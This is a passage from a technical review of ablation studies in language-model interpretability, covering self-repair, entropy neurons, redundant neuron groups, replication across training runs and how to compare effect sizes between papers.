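These studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on the kind of text the models were trained on. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and used a million tokens for most models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair when results were averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

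The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit of the correct token. Even for the same head, later parts of the model might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Multiplying every ablation effect by a constant would therefore not recover the direct effects.

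Some of the repair needs no other unit. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length, as part of a step called layer normalisation (LayerNorm). Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

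If the correct answer has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. At a constant scale it would fall by 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

The amount of repair a study finds depends on the score it uses, because the change in scale also raises the logits of wrong answers. If a wrong answer has a logit of 12, the logit difference falls from 3 to 1.02 × 2.5 = 2.55, a drop of 0.45, which is almost the full direct effect. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

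Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because dividing by small direct effects gives extreme values, and they had to limit each share to between 0 and 100%.

MLP neurons account for some of the remaining self-repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Removing a fixed list of neurons therefore cannot switch off self-repair for such a head.

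### Neurons with a larger total effect

The total effect can also exceed the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found this in early layers, which have almost no direct effect but supply information that later layers need. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the total effect can also be larger at the very end of the model, for "entropy neurons". Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.

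Entropy neurons are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output vectors, which point in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, roughly a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are like this. Writing in these directions lengthens the residual stream vector without favouring any token. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

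Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2 without an entropy neuron, and the neuron increases the divisor by 25%. With the neuron, the logits are 3.2 and 1.6. Removing it widens the gap from 1.6 to 2, so the first token goes from 5.0 to 7.4 times as probable as the second. If the divisor stays fixed when the neuron is removed, this ratio doesn't change.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same layer. They set each neuron to its mean over 25,600 tokens and measured the absolute change in loss, first normally (the total effect) and then with the LayerNorm divisor frozen at its original value (the direct effect). The two effects did not differ significantly for random neurons. For entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. They found similar neurons in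 Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Most of this effect would not show up in an accuracy test, because scaling all the logits leaves their order unchanged. Averaging signed changes in loss could also hide it, because extra confidence lowers the loss when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong, so the changes partly cancel. A researcher who measured direct effects instead, to avoid self-repair, would also overlook these neurons.

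### Four neurons whose joint removal causes collapse

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between single and joint effects. The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed more and more of the top-ranked ones until perplexity on a 30-token text had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

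In two Llama models, the search stopped at four neurons. Qin and colleagues then tested every subset of the four on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

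In the smaller model, removing all four neurons raises the loss by 11.4 nats, over 120 times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Someone who tested these neurons only one at a time would conclude that the model hardly uses them.

This pattern follows partly from how the search works. The search stops at the first set that crosses the threshold, so removing only the top one, two or three neurons must have done limited harm on the search text. The search did not constrain the other eleven subsets, but removing them also had mild effects.

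Qin and colleagues use the word "neuron" more broadly than usual. They count over 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model of Gurnee and colleagues has about 524,000 by the usual definition. Most of the critical neurons are at the last matrix of an MLP block, so they are probably coordinates of the block's output instead of hidden activations. Setting them to zero may also remove a large constant that later layers rely on. Qin and colleagues got the same perplexities when they repeated the test at higher numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not the loss of such a constant. Replacing the activations with their means instead of zero would test that explanation.

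Across 21 models, the smallest set had between 3 and 45 neurons. The paper's abstract mentions a perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside a 72-billion-parameter model, but that increase occurred in Gemma-7B. The 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Removing a group of units can also produce a specific wrong answer. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes the essay as arguing that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. According to Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, the essay also argues that neurons often seem to respond to unrelated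 things because they generalise repeatedly across related patterns.

In the essay's example, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba", with "Scar" at a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, and notes that the essay's broader claims don't depend on it. But the experiment doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed, or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

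Yavuz investigated those questions in three smaller models, using prompts that take two steps to answer. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each prompt, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a prompt that asks only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped when the logit of "Simba" exceeds that of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

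| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that all twelve neurons flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Fall in the logit difference, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
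| Fall in the logit difference, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Removing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Two teams could therefore correctly report sets of neurons whose removal changes the same answer, even if the sets have no neurons in common.

This redundancy differs from that of the backup heads in GPT-2. In Yavuz's groups, the effect of removing a subset was close to the sum of its neurons' single effects, and on average about a fifth smaller, whereas backup heads make the joint effect larger than the sum. Separate subsets can each flip the answer mainly because the logit difference only has to fall below zero. Suppose removing any one of six neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 2.5, removing any three flips the answer, so two sets with no neurons in common can each flip it. If it starts at 4.5, five neurons are needed, and any two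 sets of five share at least four.

The data fit this account. Two separate subsets each sufficed in 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

The group effects were similar for rephrasings of the same question, with nearly identical rankings of the subsets (a median correlation of 0.97 or 0.98). The same neurons had little effect on other questions, even though Yavuz supplied activations from the matching first step. By contrast, the twelve neurons in Yavuz's first experiment had similar effects on all questions about capitals. The new groups may not represent "Simba" specifically, however. Overwriting them with activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the logit difference, by 85% to 92%,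 so much of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer.

Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and used models far smaller than Qwen3-32B. The selection also favours neurons that matter individually, so it would probably have missed a set like the one Qin and colleagues found, in which each neuron has almost no effect alone.

### Neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and used activation times gradient to list the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often into "communities".

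A community had to pass three tests on a new prompt, all within the same set of layers. Setting its neurons to zero had to change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7 nats. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except a few that are almost always influential, had to change it by at most 0.2 nats. Setting both groups to zero together had to change it by at least 0.7 nats, to confirm that the layers mattered for that prompt. At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, the rate for shuffled communities was about 3%.

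One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 nats on 8,000 random prompts that end in "an", while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still switched off. The mean divergence from the intact model was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. When one neuron in layer 14 was the only one of the six present, the divergence fell from 4.56 to 0.68. This neuron has the largest effect on its own, but removing it changes almost nothing while the other five are present. Removing it together with one particular other neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20.

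The subset tests used 100 prompts selected because divergence was low with all six neurons in the community present and removing all six caused harm. Only the results for the subsets in between are therefore new information. Prompts that didn't meet these criteria might show less redundancy or rely on other neurons. The tests also started from a model with most MLP neurons in six layers switched off, so they don't directly measure the effect of removing one neuron from the intact model.

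Removing a single neuron from a community that copies words from earlier in the text raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so not every community is redundant.

### When a null result for one unit is uninformative

If ablating one unit has no effect, the model can do without that unit, but the unit may still take part in the computation if other units can compensate for its loss. Judged by single-unit ablation alone, both the layer-14 neuron and an idle neuron would have seemed unimportant.

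Measuring the direct effect helps tell these cases apart. A head with a large direct effect and no total effect is not idle, although other units may compensate for its loss or cancel its contribution in the intact model. A small direct effect is weaker evidence that a unit is idle, because units in early layers, entropy neurons and dormant backups can all have one.

A researcher can also repeat the ablation after removing the units most likely to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes one such method, which identifies backup units by how much their ablation effects grow once the primary units are removed. If ablating a head still has no effect after the most likely backups are removed, the head is more likely to be idle.

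A null result is still inconclusive when several units are removed at once, because the combination that matters may be larger than the ones tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any two of the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found raised perplexity by less than 10%, so a test of every pair would have missed the collapse caused by removing all four. Testing every set of four among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 17 million ablations for each prompt. In practice, researchers have to choose candidates first, and if they choose them by the effect of removing each unit alone, they will tend to leave out the units whose null results were misleading.

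## Repeating ablations in other models and training runs

Most ablation studies test a single trained model. To check a result in another model, a researcher first has to decide which neuron or head corresponds to the one ablated in the original. Head 5 of layer 3 in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data.

### Matching units

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 5 and 2 of layer 3, with all their weights, would not change the model's behavior. The same is true of neurons in an MLP layer. The order of the layers is less arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, since each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

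Researchers can match units in several ways:

- By activation: run both models on the same text and pair neurons whose activations rise and fall together.
- By attention pattern: pair heads that attend to the same positions in the same prompts.
- By relative depth: treat layer 6 of 12 as the counterpart of layer 12 of 24. This narrows the search to a layer, but not to a unit.
- By effect: take the unit whose ablation does the most damage.

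The choice of which head to compare can decide whether a result appears to replicate. In a hypothetical example, ablating head 3.5 lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.40 nats in one training run, and a second team looks for the same head in another run.

| Matching rule | Head chosen in the second run | Effect (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same index | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| Most similar attention pattern, same layer | 3.1 | 0.05 |
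| Most similar attention pattern, any layer | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| Largest effect | 0.7 | 0.60 |

In this example the function has moved up a layer, so the team would report a failure if it searched only layer 3 and a success if it searched the whole model. Matching by effect is the least informative rule. Every model has a most important head, so a team using this rule will nearly always find a large effect, whether or not the head does the same job as the original.

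Results can differ even between two definitions of the same kind of head. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether induction heads were overrepresented among the heads that their circuits shared across all word-frequency conditions. They found this overrepresentation in every Pythia model above 70 million parameters when they identified induction heads by attention to the answer token, but only in the three largest models when they used a separate set of induction-head labels.

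### Which properties should carry over

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which units in two models might correspond:

- Function: they do the same thing, so that removing either has a similar effect on behaviour.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
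- Relations: they work with the same kinds of other units.
- Configuration: their weights occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

According to Trott, function is probably the only strict requirement. The other criteria are separate claims, so a finding may generalise in one respect but not in another.

Induction heads are Trott's best example of a component that is consistent across models. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that this is because their operation is defined directly on tokens instead of on an abstract human concept, and because it helps predict the next token, which is what training rewards. By this reasoning, a unit defined by a concept from linguistics should be less consistent across models.

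Trott tested the framework on "1-back" heads, which attend to the preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Its growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The similar onset is more informative than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise will correlate strongly.

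The location of the strongest 1-back heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that these heads are consistent in when they appear but not in where they appear. The conclusion about location is less secure because it changed when Trott measured 1-back attention relative to a head's attention to the current token. Trott did not ablate any heads, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not that the models depend on it equally.

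### Attention heads in retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained over 1,200 small models to find out how often the same heads reappear. The models covered 26 set-ups with 2 to 12 layers, and models within a set-up differed only in their random seed. The two set-ups the size of GPT-2 small had five models each, and the others had 50.

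They ran the models on 100 prompts and compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights, which is 1 if two heads distribute their attention identically. For a head h in one chosen run, the stability score is

S(h) = average over the other runs of the highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, as expected with more candidates, but didn't change the overall pattern. Most heads still best matched a head at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in a neighbouring layer.

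A head can have a high score even if that particular head has not reappeared in another run. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers closely resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer are alike, each will score well whichever head in the other run it is paired with. Subtracting a head's similarity to the others in its layer from its score would help show whether the head has reappeared or the layer's heads are simply alike.

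The scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop is probably due to the first token, which can attend only to itself in every head, because that shared value counts for more in a short prompt. Replacing the training algorithm Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights differently, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed their perplexity.

To see whether stable heads matter more, Bali and colleagues set each head in the chosen run to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to be negative, and the researchers concluded that unstable heads are more important in later layers than in earlier ones. If so, the later-layer heads whose ablation matters most would also be the hardest to find again in another run.

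The evidence for this is weak. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is based on only 8 to 16 heads. With eight heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations may also have little to do with retraining, because a head unlike any other in its layer is harder to match and may also be harder for the rest of the model to replace.

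Bali and colleagues ablated heads in only one run of each set-up, so their study does not show whether ablating matching heads has similar effects. Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar effects, since separate weights determine what a head writes to the residual stream. They have released all the trained models, so another team could ablate each head and its matches in up to 50 runs and measure how much the effect varies.

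### Neurons that recur and neurons that do not

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) matched neurons by activation across five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. They recorded activations on 5 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in another. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation and subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the second model's activations within each layer. This baseline measures how closely directions that are not neurons can match the neuron. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

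By that definition, 5.7% of neurons were universal three quarters of the way through training. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and was 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. A neuron needs a match in only one of the four other models to count as universal.

Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero at once. This increased the loss and changed the model's predictions substantially, as measured by KL divergence, while ablating non-universal neurons changed them very little. The difference appeared at all three training checkpoints and with all three thresholds. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

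The size of the control group is unclear. Nandan and colleagues write that they ablated all non-universal neurons, but these make up about 94% of the roughly 37,000 neurons in GPT-2 small. It is hard to believe that a model could lose nearly all of its MLP neurons and barely change. They may have used a smaller sample, but they don't give its size, so readers cannot compare the two effects per neuron.

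If the control was adequate, the result supports the claim that neurons with a counterpart in another training run matter more, as a group, than neurons without one. It doesn't show that a neuron and its counterpart have the same effect, because Nandan and colleagues ablated whole sets instead of individual pairs, and two neurons can respond to the same text but write different vectors to the residual stream.

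### Semantic roles in models of different sizes

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) repeated an ablation across three model families. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location. The researchers had models answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in the sentence. The score, F1, is 100% if the model marks exactly the right words and 0% if it marks none of them.

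They selected neurons separately in each model instead of matching individual neurons between models. In each one, they found the main patterns of variation in the MLP activations, kept those that separated the roles, and chose the neurons that contributed most to them. They then ablated one role's neurons and measured the change in F1 on questions about that role. Negative numbers in the table mean that ablation made the answers worse, and the ± values are standard deviations over five seeds.

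| Model | Agent neurons (points) | Time neurons (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | not given |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | not given |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

Ablating random neurons changed F1 by at most 0.4 points on average. Researchers who tested only GPT-2 Small would have concluded that agent neurons matter and time neurons do not, and they would have concluded the opposite if they had tested only GPT-2 Medium. Ablating agent neurons has less effect in the larger models of both families, but ablating time neurons has more effect in the larger GPT-2 models, so larger models do not always depend less on the selected neurons.

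OpenAI released only one trained GPT-2 of each size, so the five seeds must vary the added question-answering layer or the test, and the ± values don't include differences between training runs of GPT-2. Some of the gap between 9.4 and 0.8 could therefore be variation that would also appear between two training runs of GPT-2 Small. The similar decline in Pythia makes it less likely that this variation explains the whole gap.

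Griffiths and Musolesi used a different protocol for their own four models, which have 0.4 to 57 million parameters without embeddings:

- No retraining (GPT-2 and Pythia): train a question-answering layer on top of the frozen model, set the neurons to zero, and test again.
- Retraining (their own models): set the neurons' weights to zero, train the whole model on the questions, and then test it.

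The first protocol tests whether the model uses the neurons to answer. The second tests whether the model can learn the task without them, and other neurons can take over their role. Because the rest of the model changes as well, the second protocol doesn't measure an ablation effect in the usual sense. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore compare only the direction of the trend between the families, not the size of the effects.

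In the researchers' own models, removing the agent neurons changed F1 by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. They suggest that agent neurons interfere with the task in larger models. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores before ablation were very low. The smallest model started at 2.9%, so ablation reduced its score to zero. The largest started at 9.6%, although models of that size averaged 65.8% on the full test after ordinary training. The researchers attribute the low scores to the smaller number of questions for each role, but fewer questions would make a score noisier, not systematically lower.

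They also argue that the computation becomes more spread out in larger models. To test this, they removed whole attention and MLP blocks and counted how many were needed to account for 80% of the total effect. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 blocks in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. But as a share of all blocks, it fell from 58% to 44%, so the effect was slightly more concentrated. The count therefore doesn't establish why the agent neurons matter less.

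### Heads for ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that help a model interpret words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used the distance between the model's vectors for the word in two sentences to predict people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The predictions explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M (R² = 0.15) and 52% for Pythia-410M (R² = 0.52).

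They ablated each head by changing the weights that determine where it attends, rather than setting its output to zero. In one version they set these weights to zero, which should make the head spread its attention roughly evenly. In the other they restored the weights from the first step of training.

| | Pythia-14M, best layer | Pythia-410M, average over layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra loss of R², weights set to zero | 0.03 | 0.001 |
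| Extra loss of R², weights from step 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

"Extra" means beyond the loss from ablating control heads, averaged over training. Rivière and Trott estimate an overall difference of about 30-fold between the models. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads, so each head would have a much smaller effect even if all contributed equally. Its best-performing layer, the final one, showed no detectable extra loss.

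Rivière and Trott followed ablation effects through training only in the main release of each model. For the nine other runs of Pythia-14M, they measured performance and attention but did not ablate anything. Both measures rose sharply at similar points in every run. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

Anyone extending the ablations to those runs would need to carefully choose the prompts used to match heads between runs. In the main model, heads 3.1 and 3.2 both attend to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2 attended mainly to "of". A team that used only the original sentences could easily pair head 3.1 in one run with a counterpart of head 3.2 in another. Because the two heads matter at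 different stages of training, the team might then conclude that the effect had failed to replicate when it had tested a different kind of head.

### Replicating a role or an effect size

A replication in another model can test whether some unit in that model plays the same role, and whether removing it has an effect of similar size. There is better evidence for the same role than for a similar effect size. Trott's 1-back heads appeared in models of all four sizes, and the heads for ambiguous words had recognisable counterparts in every run of Pythia-14M. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites earlier work that found "successor heads", which map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4", in several large language models. Most of this evidence concerns what heads attend to or write, so it is stronger evidence that a role exists than that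 the model depends on it.

Larger models have more heads to search, so it is easier to find one that fits a given role. A claim that such a head exists therefore needs a definition fixed in advance and a fair control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared heads selected for induction with random heads from the same layers, and ablating one random set in Pythia 1B had an unexpectedly large effect. Eight further draws showed that the result depended mainly on which random heads were chosen. With only one draw per model, this chance variation can look like a difference between models.

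Finding important units in a new model may replicate only the method. Huang selected a new set of heads in DistilGPT2 and does not claim that they play the same role as those in GPT-2. Yavuz also selected new neurons in each model across three model families, so the pattern of redundancy recurred rather than the effect of any particular neuron.

There is little evidence that effect sizes carry over between models of different sizes. The effects of ablating agent neurons and heads for ambiguous words changed by a factor of ten or more from one size to another. Whether effect sizes carry over between models that differ only in their random seed is largely untested, since none of these studies ablated individual matched units in more than one run.

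## Comparing and pooling effects from different papers

Two published effects are directly comparable only if both papers ablated the same unit, used the same kind of inputs, token positions and replacement value, and scored the change in the same way. If only the scoring method differs, a reader can sometimes convert one score into the other. With any other mismatch, the papers measured different quantities, and only a new experiment can show how much of the difference between their results comes from the mismatch.

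Papers can also differ in which later parts of the model they recompute after an ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* distinguishes a full ablation, which removes everything a head contributes, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes the head's contribution to what later heads write but keeps its contribution to where they attend. A head that mainly affects where later heads attend could therefore have a large effect in one paper and almost none in another, even if both papers set its output to zero.

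*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday", illustrates how much results can depend on the type of effect measured. Its figure for successorship is 33% for the direct effect with resampled values, 27% for the total effect with means, and 6.5% for the indirect effect with means. Switching from means to resampled values made far less difference, changing the indirect effect only from 6.5% to 5.8%. By indirect effect, the head's number-comparison behaviour scored higher than successorship, at 12%.

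### Putting scores on a common scale

Papers usually publish averages, and only some averages can be converted.

| The paper reports | The reader wants | Extra data required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss in bits | Average loss in nats | None (multiply by 0.693) |
| Perplexity before and after | Rise in average loss | None (take the log of the ratio) |
| Average log-probability of both the right and the wrong answer | Average logit difference | None (subtract) |
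| Fall as a share of the average score | Fall in the original units | The intact average |
| Average probability | Average log-probability | The probability on each input |
| Accuracy | Average logit difference | The logits on each input |
| Average KL divergence | Fall in log-probability | The probabilities on each input |

For example, a rise in perplexity from 17.9 to 18.5 is a rise in loss of log(18.5/17.9), or 0.033 nats. The third conversion works because the term that involves the rest of the vocabulary is the same for both answers, so it cancels on every input and therefore in the average. The conversions in the last three rows fail because the relation between the two scores is curved or has a threshold, so the same average can come from many sets of inputs.

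Authors could avoid most of this trouble by publishing a few numbers for each input, before and after ablation. Readers can calculate logit difference, probability and log-probability from the logits of the right and wrong answers and the log of the sum of all exponentiated logits. If authors also publish the highest logit of any token, readers can calculate accuracy, except where there are ties. Readers need the whole distribution to calculate KL divergence.

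If no conversion is possible, each effect can still be compared with the effects of the paper's own control units. Huang reports that 90% of the random sets of five heads had an average effect between −0.033 and 0.113 nats. If these averages follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.044, and the selected heads' effect of 0.412 nats is about 8.6 standard deviations above the random mean. For the layer-matched sets, the range was 0.001 to 0.098, and the same calculation gives about 12 standard deviations. The selected heads stand out against both controls, but the number of standard deviations changes by 40% with the choice of control, so it is a poor measure of effect size.

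### A worked example with two papers

Suppose two papers ablate head 7.4 in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 500 from 15 templates | 1,000 from one template |
| Positions | All | Last only |
| Replacement | Zero | Mean over prompts with other names |
| Score | Logit difference | Share of prompts on which the model prefers the right name |
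| Intact → ablated | 3.50 → 2.80 | 98% → 95% |

Paper A reports that the logit difference falls by 20%, and paper B reports that accuracy falls by 3 points. These figures are on different scales, so the smaller number in paper B is not evidence that it failed to replicate the effect.

Estimating the logit difference in paper B requires an assumption about how it varies across prompts. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ that ablation does not change. An accuracy of 98% means the average is 2.05σ above zero, and 95% means 1.64σ above zero, so the ablation lowered the average by 0.41σ. If σ is 1.7, the fall is 0.70, the same as in paper A. If σ is 0.5, the fall is 0.20. Paper B does not report σ, so its accuracy figures are compatible with an effect equal to paper A's and with one less than a third as large.

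The authors of paper B can answer the question from their stored logits. Say they find a fall of 0.30. That leaves a gap of 0.40, which might come from the replacement value, the positions or the prompts. Someone could then start from paper A's settings and switch to paper B's one at a time:

- Paper A's settings: 0.70
- with paper B's replacement value: 0.40
- and only at the last position: 0.35
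- and on paper B's prompts: 0.30

Most of the gap comes from the replacement value, so the two papers do not contradict each other. The share attributed to each choice can depend on the order in which the choices are switched, because they may interact. Running all eight combinations would show whether they do. If the final step had given 0.60 instead of paper B's 0.30, paper B's result would have failed to reproduce, and the next thing to check would be the code.

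### Remeasuring the units under one protocol

When two papers study different units on different prompts, a difference in effect could come from either the units or the prompts, even if the methods are identical. Suppose one paper finds an effect of 0.6 for head P on its prompts, and another finds an effect of 0.3 for head Q on its own. Q could still matter more than P on both sets of prompts. If someone tested both heads on both sets, Q might have an effect of 0.9 on the first paper's prompts, and P might have an effect of 0.2 on the second paper's. P's reported effect would then be larger only because the first paper's prompts produce larger effects for both heads.

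A crossed design, which tests every unit on every set of inputs, usually requires new runs because published measurements rarely overlap enough. When Noël selected tokens separately for each of six dictionaries, only 49 of 5,436 combinations of latent and token were common to all six, too few to separate the effect of the token from that of the dictionary.

It also helps to check that two results files contain the same units before comparing them. Noël found that his own analysis had compared two sizes of test text using files that shared only 7 of 240 latents, so a difference between samples of latents had looked like an effect of having more text. His code now blocks comparisons between files that share less than 80% of their latents.

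A shared benchmark can fix many of these choices in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for methods that locate circuits or particular concepts inside a model. Its four circuit tasks are the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each input has a fixed altered version, which supplies the replacement activations. The score is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and altered inputs, so researchers cannot choose which wrong token to compare against. The benchmark also has a private test set, which for the Mary and John task contains names and objects absent from the public data.

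Fixed data would at least remove disagreements about the baseline. Mueller and colleagues report an accuracy of 92% for GPT-2 small on their version of the Mary and John task. Other researchers, using their own prompts and definitions, found 99.3% and 79.7%.

The benchmark does not rank individual heads, however. For a circuit C, Mueller and colleagues calculate

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

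where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. They let each method find circuits C_k that contain up to a share k of the model's edges, with ten values of k from 0.1% to 100%, and summarise the results as

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

This circuit–model distance is 0 if the circuits match the model at every size. It is a score for the method that found the circuits, and a method could score well without accurately estimating the effect of any particular head.

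Methods also tend to score better when they use the same ablation as the benchmark. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based search had a distance of 0.03 (lower is better) with activations from the altered inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this order because the final test also uses activations from the altered inputs. The result does not show that means are a worse way to measure a head's importance in general.

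They acknowledge that the altered inputs largely define the task. If the altered sentence replaces a name with a random one, the model has to choose the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. A single-head study could still use the benchmark's prompts, altered versions and score, and its effects would be comparable with those of any other study that did the same. The only other choices the studies would have to match are the token positions and what to recalculate.

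### Rerunning one analysis under many defensible choices

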